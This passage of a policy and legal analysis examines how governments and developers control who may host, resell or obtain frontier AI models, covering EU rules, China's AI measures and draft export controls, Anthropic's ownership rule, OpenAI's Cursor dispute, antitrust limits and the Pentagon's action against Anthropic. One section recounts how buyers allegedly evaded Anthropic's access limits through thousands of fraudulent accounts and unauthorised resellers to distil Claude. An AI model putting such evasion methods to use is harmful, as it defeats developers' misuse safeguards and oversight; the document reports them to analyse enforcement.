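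The authorities published their first list of 19 suppliers on November 18, 2025. It includes the European cloud subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and Tata Consultancy Services. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies, all host frontier models, so financial supervisors already oversee some important hosts. The supervisors examine whether the hosts' services to banks are secure and reliable, but not whether other customers can misuse a model.

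The 12 months for this first group ended in November 2026. The deadline probably excluded nobody. The authorities had designated the European companies of several American groups, and the foreign companies on the list, such as IBM and Tata, belong to groups with long-established European businesses. On a strict reading, a sister company in Europe is not a subsidiary of the designated company, but a large group can easily reorganize to make it one. The rule mainly affects a future supplier that becomes essential to banks while serving them entirely from abroad, as a fast-growing AI developer might.

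The burden of the contract rules is better documented than their benefits. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 financial companies, only 6.5 per cent of the registers of suppliers passed all 116 data-quality checks. About half of the others failed fewer than five, so many of the faults may have been minor. Still, most banks struggled to produce an error-free list of their contracts, despite having compliance departments and decades of experience with outsourcing rules.

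### Could the EU treat developers and hosts the same way?

A law modelled on Articles 28 to 30 would let a developer license a frontier model only to hosts that accept prescribed terms. The host would have to keep the filters on, store logs, report incidents, admit inspectors, impose the same terms on resellers and delete the weights when the contract ends. In the running example, the developer would learn that the filter was off, or would at least have a right to find out. A careless host could not get softer terms from another covered developer, because all of them would have to demand the same ones. That would particularly help small developers, which have little bargaining power against a large cloud company.

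The subsidiary rule would be less useful. Under DORA, it applies only to suppliers that regulators designate because many banks depend on them. But a small host can endanger the public as much as a large one if it lets anyone use a powerful model without safeguards, and the host in the example would probably never have enough customers depending on it to be designated. A duty to appoint an EU representative, which the AI Act already imposes on foreign developers, would suit it better and cost less.

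Banks and AI developers also have different incentives to inspect. A bank inspects its supplier partly because it loses money when its payments fail. A developer earns fees from a host's customers, and the victims of misuse are usually strangers to both companies, so the developer might inspect as little as the law allowed. The law would have to make the developer liable for poor supervision, or require that inspection reports also go to the AI Office.

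Hosts would object most to showing their records to developers. Google and Microsoft build their own models and also host competitors' models, so inspections could expose trade secrets. Data-protection law and customers' wish to keep their prompts from the developer would also limit what hosts could share. An independent auditor could inspect the host and tell the developer only whether the safeguards were working. DORA already lets banks appoint outside auditors and share the cost of an audit.

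Audit costs could push the market toward the largest hosts, because a small host in Portugal would pay for much the same audit as Amazon but have far fewer customers to spread the cost over. EU courts would also ask whether the restriction was proportionate, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. As in the United States, a condition such as keeping logs would be easier to defend than a ban on all foreign hosts. A rule requiring foreign AI hosts to set up an EU subsidiary might also breach trade commitments, which make special allowance for financial supervision.

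The EU already claims authority over foreign companies that sell on its market, so it could amend the AI Act to put duties directly on anyone who runs a frontier model for European customers. It might then not need developers to police those hosts. Unlike rules copied from DORA, these duties would cover a host that downloaded open weights and has no contract with the developer. Restrictions on partners would still help against a foreign host that ignores European orders, because the developer could stop supplying it with new models. The EU looks unlikely to adopt either measure soon, since it has just spent a year simplifying the Act and postponing its duties for high-risk systems.

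## China: foreign models at home and Chinese models on foreign servers

China puts duties directly on any company that offers generative AI to the public there, even one that only runs another developer's model. The EU has not done this for frontier models. In practice, China's rule leads foreign companies to look for Chinese partners. In October 2026 the government also proposed requiring Chinese developers to get a licence before giving their most advanced models to foreign hosts.

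### Who may offer a model to the Chinese public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures took effect on August 15 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A "provider" is anyone who offers such a service, including through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use a model. If the host in the running example were in Shanghai, it would be a provider even though it trained no models, and the reseller might be one too.

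Providers are responsible for what their models produce. They must keep out content that Chinese law forbids, such as calls to overthrow the state. When they find illegal output, they must correct the model and report it to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people also needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. A 2024 technical standard for that assessment calls for at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse to answer.

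An app that only calls a model already on file can use a simpler registration with a local office. A company can therefore avoid the harder filing procedure by choosing a partner whose model the regulator has already accepted. The CAC reported 302 filed services at the end of 2024, and local offices registered another 105 apps and functions that year.

The Measures do not apply to a company that uses generative AI internally and offers nothing to the Chinese public, though data and network laws still apply. The CAC can tell the relevant agencies to take "technical measures" against non-compliant services supplied from abroad, which in practice means blocking them. China can do this without fining the foreign company or asking another country's courts for help.

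Blocking does not stop a Chinese company from connecting its own app to a foreign model, so the authorities have also pressured domestic platforms. In February 2023, before the Measures existed, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, directly or through third parties. Tencent suspended several outside services that claimed to provide it. About two weeks before the Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store and told at least one developer that such apps needed a licence.

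### Apple's search for a Chinese partner

Apple then needed approval for its own AI features. In late 2024 a senior CAC official said foreign device makers would find approval "simple and straightforward" if they used Chinese models that regulators had already approved, according to MacTech's *It's official* (2025). Companies without a local partner could expect a long and difficult process. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use his company's Qwen models.

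BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* reported in June 2025 that Apple planned to run its own models on the device, under a layer from Alibaba that would filter material the Chinese government objects to. Baidu, another Chinese technology company, would handle visual search. The arrangement covered only devices bought in China, so a visitor with an American iPhone would keep the original version of Apple Intelligence.

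Approval took another year. Apple briefly switched the features on for some Chinese users in March 2026, before it had permission (MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*, 2026). On July 15 the CAC put Apple's service on its approved list, along with services from Huawei and Xiaomi (The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*). The industry ministry later cleared Qwen and an Alibaba image and video generator for use on iPhones, according to Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*.

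Apple released a test version to developers on November 4 and planned to release it publicly in December. Global Times' *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market* reported complaints from some early users that Siri ended the conversation if they declined to use Qwen. The Chinese version lacks Apple's new AI-based Siri.

No article of the Measures requires a foreign company to have a Chinese partner, but officials can push companies toward one by making one approval route much slower than another. They may still accept some foreign technology. Adnkronos' *Apple Intelligence arriva in Cina con iOS 27.3* cites an August Reuters report that Apple had trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. If that model is part of the approved service, the practice resembles a conditional ban, with a local partner as the condition.

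### Which Chinese models the draft export rules cover

China has restricted some AI exports since 2020, when it added personalized recommendation technology to its export-control catalogue during the dispute over TikTok. On October 16, 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

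The prohibited group includes AI that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. The restricted technologies include tools for finding software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and software that links more than 10,000 AI chips, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

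For large models, the licence requirement covers the weights, source code, architecture and methods for faster training and operation. A model is covered if it meets any of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights)
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

The computing test alone would cover no released Chinese model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, have more than 2 trillion parameters. Many Chinese models activate only a small part of their network for each task, which keeps total computing low even as parameter counts grow. Developers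 could avoid the parameter test by keeping a model slightly below the limit.

The ranking test is much less predictable. It relies on public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organizations and large platforms, and the possible measures include overall performance, specialized abilities, volume of use, safety and training efficiency. The draft does not specify whose ranking counts. A model with 1 trillion parameters might need a licence in October because it ranks ninth in coding, but not in December, after rivals have overtaken it. A developer could also need a licence because its model did well in a safety test.

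A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a broad category that includes information whose leak could endanger the economy or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes such training as an additional condition for models above 2 trillion parameters, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the two as separate entries, so a model that large would need a licence whatever its training data. They say the important-data entry exempts a model if such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the model meets several security conditions.

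The comment period closed on November 15. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on December 3, still describes the additions as proposed.

### Selling access or handing over the model

In answers to reporters about the draft, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who only queries a model does not acquire the technology, but a foreign host that receives the weights does.

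| How a covered Chinese model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | No licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Copy on a foreign host's servers | Licence |
| New open-weight release | Licence, with automatic approval available |
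| Weights already public | No licence |

Suppose the developer in the running example is in Beijing and the host is in São Paulo. The developer would need a licence before handing over the weights, even if it kept all the intellectual property. Under China's existing technology-export regulations, it must first apply for a letter of intent, and officials have 30 working days to decide on the application. It may not begin substantive negotiations with the host until it has the letter, so the government can stop the deal before the parties have agreed a price. After the two companies sign, officials have another 15 working days to decide on the licence.

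The reseller would probably need no Chinese licence, because it sells only access. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was much stricter and required a licence even for foreign users who never received the weights. China's draft gives its developers a reason to serve foreign customers themselves, which would leave the developers in control of the safeguards and logs. But the ministry's answers don't make a licence depend on whether a foreign host keeps a misuse filter on.

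The export control is unusually favourable to open weights. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and new open-source releases qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says will let companies export almost as soon as they file. But a developer would still have to tell the government before releasing a covered model. Akin notes that officials have not published all the details of these concessions, so it is unclear when they could refuse.

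### Foreign-owned servers

US chip limits push Chinese developers to rent advanced chips abroad, but the ministry has not clearly explained how the draft would treat servers that foreign companies own. Suppose the Beijing developer trains a model with 3 trillion parameters at home and sells API access to Europeans from rented machines in Malaysia. The Europeans receive only access, but the developer must first copy the weights to Malaysia, which looks like the overseas deployment that needs a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal discuss the API exemption using the example of a model that stays on servers in China.

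The developer might not qualify for automatic approval either. The ministry offers it for a developer's own cloud abroad and for computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate. Rented Malaysian servers are neither, although the ministry also refers more generally to situations where the risk is "relatively controllable". The developer could argue that this covers sealed machines whose owner cannot read the weights. An Alibaba data centre in Singapore is harder to classify because it is Chinese-owned but does not belong to the developer.

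Training abroad raises a different problem, because the weights of a model trained in Malaysia were never in China and so were never exported from there. The developer's engineers would still have to send code and architecture designs from Beijing, and both are controlled for a covered model. The draft leaves unclear whether they are controlled before training, when the model has a planned size but no weights or ranking. The developer might claim the automatic licence for joint research with foreign resources, but renting servers is not really joint research.

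China could use a broader law, the Export Control Law, which governs military and dual-use goods. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* explains that the law covers shipments out of China and also Chinese companies that supply controlled items to foreigners. If the government put advanced models on the dual-use list, it could claim authority over a Chinese developer's deal with a foreign host even if the weights had never been in China.

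### Transfers that companies must already register

Registration has been compulsory since October 16, although the licence rules are still a draft. It applies to all 40 listed technologies, including exports that had begun but were not complete on that date. etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) gives four situations in which a company must register:

- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad
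- it licenses technology in China for use abroad
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China
- the ministry specifically requires registration

The company reports who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at what expected price. It must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list.

The Beijing developer therefore has to register before licensing weights to the São Paulo host. Ordinary API sales probably do not require registration, because the customer gets no licence to the underlying technology, though the ministry's express exemption for APIs concerns the future licensing system. Sharing within a company is less clear, because a developer that copies weights to its own machines abroad has not obviously licensed them to anyone, but it may have if a foreign subsidiary runs the machines. ChinaTalk points out that the registration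 form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be meant for internal sharing and open-source releases.

The rule on changes of control resembles the Manus case. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk concludes that moving abroad would no longer let a company escape Chinese control. That conclusion may be too strong, because the rule concerns technology in China, and a start-up could argue that its technology had already left the country. The government would then ask whether the earlier move was an unregistered or unlicensed export.

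Registration has not stopped open releases. A state broadcaster's social media account reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing (ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). Both are leading developers, and smaller companies may not get results as quickly.

### Security reasons and commercial costs

The Commerce Ministry justifies the draft mainly by the danger that criminals or hostile groups could use AI to attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. It also wants to keep AI under human control. These reasons support the entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery better than the general test for large models, because a high ranking for volume of use or training efficiency does not make a model dangerous. An attacker could also misuse a covered model through an API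 or by downloading its open weights, the two routes that the draft restricts least. The ministry could defend its leniency toward APIs by pointing out that their operators can filter requests and cut users off, but this defence does not cover open weights.

The draft protects Chinese technology from foreign competitors more consistently. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models, chips and computing clusters are mainly about intellectual property. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a defence of the draft in state media, complains that American investment rules have led some funds to make Chinese start-ups move abroad. It mentions an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States.

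Developers may need licences for more of their models as the models grow. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. According to ChinaTalk, companies have a reason to release large models quickly, before the rules become final, because weights that are already public would stay exempt. Product updates are another uncertainty. Even before the draft, Mondaq's article described disagreement over whether each new version of a model sent to a device abroad is a separate export.

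Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to involve lawyers when they design a product, because the choice between an API and a local copy of the model can determine whether they need a licence. That choice also affects foreign customers, since a Brazilian hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own servers, for example, cannot simply switch to an API in China.

Many foreign companies already depend on Chinese models. National Law Review reported that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Developers in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have built national models on Alibaba's Qwen. These developers can keep the versions they have downloaded, but *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) warns that businesses in India face uncertainty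 about future releases and their commercial use. A foreign host that chose Chinese weights to avoid losing access to American models may therefore need Beijing's permission for the next version.

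## Restrictions that developers impose themselves: ownership rules, resale terms and the Cursor decision

Developers also restrict their partners when no law requires it. Anthropic refuses customers controlled by Chinese companies, wherever they operate, and in August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying a coding tool because it did not trust the tool's new owner. A private restriction can take effect in a day, but it binds only those who agree to the contract, and the developer can drop it when its interests change.

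### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already barred the use of Claude in countries it does not support, including China, but companies from those countries still got access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organizations controlled through their ownership from an unsupported region. These include any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

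Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 55 per cent of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a Singapore software firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shenzhen company 33 per cent of the firm, which is below Anthropic's 50 per cent limit. In sanctions cases, the US Treasury would instead count the whole 60 per cent, because the Shenzhen company owns a majority of the holding company. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method, but it probably bars the firm under either one. It gives the 50 per cent figure only as an example of control, and the Shenzhen company controls the firm through the holding company.

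The general test of control might also exclude a joint venture that a Chinese and a French company own equally, if the Chinese partner appoints most of the board. The numerical test would not exclude it, because that test covers only ownership of more than half.

Anthropic argues that China can compel companies under its control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, wherever they operate. It also fears that they will use Claude to develop their own models and compete with American and allied companies. The rule therefore protects Anthropic's commercial position as well as national security. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

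OpenAI had begun blocking access from China in 2024, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) was too broad in calling Anthropic's restriction the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. The ownership test was new, and it is stricter than US law in some respects. Anthropic's terms bar the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company from buying a Claude subscription, but under the November 2026 chip rule the same subsidiary can rent 1,000 advanced chips in Virginia without a licence.

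### Resale terms, and who can enforce them on a cloud

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limit resale in their standard terms. The table compares the versions in force in 2025. A negotiated contract can depart from these terms, as OpenAI's agreement with Samsung SDS does.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | Only with Anthropic's approval | No reselling or leasing of accounts, and no sale of access keys | No sublicensing, and no offering of a near-copy of the API |
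| Countries | Supported countries only, plus the ownership rule | Supported countries only | Available regions only, including for the customer's own users |
| Using output to train competing models | Prohibited | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | Prohibited |

All three developers let customers build and sell products that use their models. A company may sell a legal research tool that uses Claude, but it needs Anthropic's approval to sell plain access to Claude. An app that adds little more than a new screen design is hard to classify as one or the other.

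When a cloud company sells the model, these limits must also bind the cloud company's customers. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS makes customers accept the developer's licence terms, which gives the developer a direct contract with each customer that a flow-down clause usually doesn't provide. But AWS keeps the logs, so Anthropic may lack evidence that a customer broke the terms. On Microsoft's cloud, where Anthropic operates Claude itself, it has both the contractual right and much of the evidence. For Gemini on Google's cloud, the developer and the host are the same company.

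A host's country policy may also differ from the developer's. When OpenAI began blocking access from China in July 2024, Microsoft said eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service. A developer that wants the same limits everywhere has to negotiate them with each host.

### Unauthorised resellers and copied models

Some buyers ignore the terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The aim was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

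Commercial services that resell Claude without permission supplied the access. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and the resellers used outside cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own service.

Anthropic made further accusations in September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relies partly on Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot had allegedly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, nearly 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as its own. The customers did not know that their prompts, some of them sensitive, were going to an American company. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company, which would make MiniMax an unauthorised reseller of its rivals' models.

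Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute, produced these figures, and outsiders cannot check them. It decided which accounts were fraudulent and who was behind them, and it can count only what it detected. It attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, nearly seven times the February figure, but better detection may explain part of the increase. A count of exchanges also does not show how much a copied model improved. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, relaying a CNBC report, noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

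Other American developers have made similar claims. According to the online journal Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access limits and systematically collected its models' answers. Opening accounts under false identities breaches a developer's terms whatever the buyer does with the answers. It is less clear when distillation itself is misuse and when it is standard industry practice, a question Fortune (2026) raised.

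Contractual restrictions work best on a partner that wants to keep its supplier. The main penalty is losing the account, which matters little to a buyer that can open another under a different name. A statutory ban on dealing with uncovered resellers would not solve this problem, because Anthropic already refuses to supply these buyers and did not know who they were. A duty to check identities, like the one in the proposed US rule on cloud resellers, would help more, although some buyers would present false documents.

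Enforcement also depends on who has the logs. Anthropic could study traffic on its own service but needed other companies' help to see the same actors elsewhere, and it acknowledged that no company can solve the problem alone. In the running example, where the host keeps all the logs, the developer might never learn that the reseller's customers were copying its model.

A developer's terms may not bind a third party that obtains its model's outputs. Anthropic accused SenseTime, another Chinese company, of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. If SenseTime never agreed to Anthropic's terms, Anthropic could sue only a vendor that had agreed to them for breach of contract, though it might have a claim against SenseTime if it could show that SenseTime induced the breach. Copyright probably would not help. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington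 held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so purely machine-written answers are unlikely to be protected.

Cutting off accounts can still slow copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that a company copying models needs fresh access after each release. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that stopping the practice completely was very hard but slowing it was worth the effort, according to Adevărul.

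### OpenAI, Cursor and SpaceX

Cursor is a code editor in which programmers can choose among several developers' models. The company behind it was a customer of OpenAI. In June 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which already owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, agreed to buy that company for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor on November 12 and supply no future models in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses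 now belonged to SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had a greater responsibility to ensure that its coming model, Astra, was used properly.

The decision also had commercial advantages. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argued that the decision made access to models a means of competing and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI could have been sincere about SpaceX's record and still have welcomed that result.

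Even after the cutoff, programmers could have continued to use OpenAI's models in the editor by entering keys from their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. OpenAI would then have had a direct contract with each programmer and the power to close an account. But SpaceX might still have been able to collect the answers if the editor handled the requests.

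OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On November 12 it extended access without setting a new deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the editor Grok Build. The agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

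Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* points out that OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. It repeats some of TechCrunch's guesses, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public. OpenAI itself credited technical progress by the two teams, so some of the new protections may be technical rather than contractual.

The threat to leave probably helped OpenAI get better terms, and a flat statutory ban would have ruled out this compromise. But outsiders cannot tell whether the new protections resolve OpenAI's August objections or whether the business became too valuable to lose. A regulator that relied on private refusals to keep models away from untrustworthy partners would face the same problem.

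### When refusing to supply breaks competition law

American companies may generally choose their customers, as the Supreme Court held in United States v. Colgate (1919). Competition law can limit that freedom if a company refuses to deal in order to gain or keep a monopoly. In Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint ticket with the fourth and refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, but in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) it described the Aspen case as at or near the outer limit of liability.

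The federal appeals court that covers California set a demanding test in FTC v. Qualcomm (2020). The company must have ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing in a product it already sells to other similar customers. Its only conceivable reason for doing so must be to give up short-term gains for higher long-term profits from excluding competitors.

The Cursor decision resembled Aspen in that OpenAI planned to end nearly four years of dealing with a company that competed with Codex. But Cursor's users could still have bought access from OpenAI at standard prices, and OpenAI had a plausible reason for the decision other than excluding a rival. SpaceX would also have had to show that OpenAI had a monopoly or was dangerously close to one, which would have been difficult while Anthropic, Google and SpaceX itself sold competing models.

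EU law is stricter, though only for dominant companies. In United Brands v Commission (1978), the Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier may not cut off a long-standing customer whose orders are ordinary. Under Bronner (1998), a new customer traditionally had to show that it could not compete without the product. The Court relaxed that requirement in Alphabet v AGCM (2025), which concerned Google's refusal to make its car platform work with another company's charging app. Because Google had opened the platform to outside apps, its refusal could be illegal even if the app could survive without access.

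A developer that offers its API to almost everyone somewhat resembles Google in that case. The Court accepted that a threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal, so a dominant developer could still reject a host without safeguards. It would need evidence about that host, and a general reference to AI safety would probably not be enough.

### Joint refusals by several developers

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to supply any host that ran their models without a misuse filter. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act restricts such agreements even if none of the three has a monopoly. In Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC (1941), dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and stopping the copying did not justify it, even if the copying was unlawful. Developers that jointly boycotted resellers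 linked to distillation would have to show how their case differed.

Courts no longer condemn every boycott automatically. Under Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), they are more likely to condemn one automatically if the group behind it has market power or controls something its targets need to compete. Three leading developers might meet that description. Otherwise a court would weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, and the developers could argue that a common standard makes customers more willing to use hosted models.

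Developers could not simply argue that competition is dangerous. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that lower prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule.

Developers have more freedom to share information. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud companies, and Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States (1925) supports this kind of exchange. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share information about buyers who were abusing their contracts to get more cement than they were entitled to. Each developer would still have to decide for itself whether to cut a customer off.

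### How a legal duty to refuse would change the analysis

If Congress prohibited developers from supplying hosts that lack filters, each developer could comply without making any agreement with its competitors. In Fisher v. City of Berkeley (1986), the Supreme Court held that a city's rent limits were not a conspiracy, because the city had imposed them and the landlords had complied. If a federal duty clearly conflicted with competition law, courts would probably apply the more specific statute, as the Supreme Court did for share offerings in Credit Suisse v. Billing (2007).

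A developer that refuses a careless host today may lose the revenue to a competitor that accepts the host. A legal duty on every developer to refuse such hosts would also remove this deterrent, without developers needing an illegal agreement among themselves.

States need to take more care when their laws let companies write the rules. In California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum (1980), the Court struck down a scheme in which wine producers set resale prices and California enforced them without review. To protect private restrictions from federal competition law, a state must clearly adopt them as state policy and actively supervise them. A state that let the leading developers decide together which hosts were acceptable would therefore need officials to review their decisions. It could largely avoid this problem if the legislature set the conditions itself.

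European competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative, as the Court of Justice explained in Commission v Ladbroke Racing (1997). A European law that left a developer no choice would therefore protect it from those rules, but a duty under American law would be a less certain defence.

In both the United States and Europe, a developer would be protected only for refusals that the law required. If the law required a host to have a filter and logs, and the host had both, a developer that still refused to deal with it would be making its own choice. A dominant developer might then have to justify the refusal under ordinary competition law, particularly if the host belonged to a rival.

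## The Pentagon's attempt to keep its contractors from dealing with Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Most of the earlier examples involved a government trying to keep a developer away from a risky partner, but here the government treated the developer as the risk and tried to use government contracts to isolate it. The announcement failed in court because no statute supported it, but a narrower order that keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon has so far survived.

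### The dispute over two uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for tasks such as offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

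In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

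On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop anyone connected with the Pentagon from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### What the posts claimed and what the orders did

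The next afternoon President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

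Taken literally, that sentence would have cut Anthropic off from its main hosts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military and offer Claude to their customers. Each would have had to choose between its military contracts and Anthropic, even if it supplied Claude only to hospitals and banks.

The formal orders were much narrower. On March 3 Hegseth excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on certain Pentagon purchases, through separate determinations under two procurement statutes. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to add the ban to their contracts with defence companies. These documents neither repeated nor withdrew the earlier ban on all commercial activity.

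Companies reacted more broadly than the formal orders required, much as banks have done when de-risking. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate.

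### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from the defence authorisation act for 2011. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system, such as one used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The statute also covers information technology a contractor supplies for such a system, but the regulations leave out equipment the contractor acquires only incidentally.

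The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to information technology generally. Its definition of supply-chain risk covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The statute lets an agency refuse to buy from a supplier and direct its contractors not to use that supplier as a subcontractor.

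Under both statutes, the official must find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 normally gives the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency can postpone this step if the matter is urgent, and Hegseth relied on that exception.

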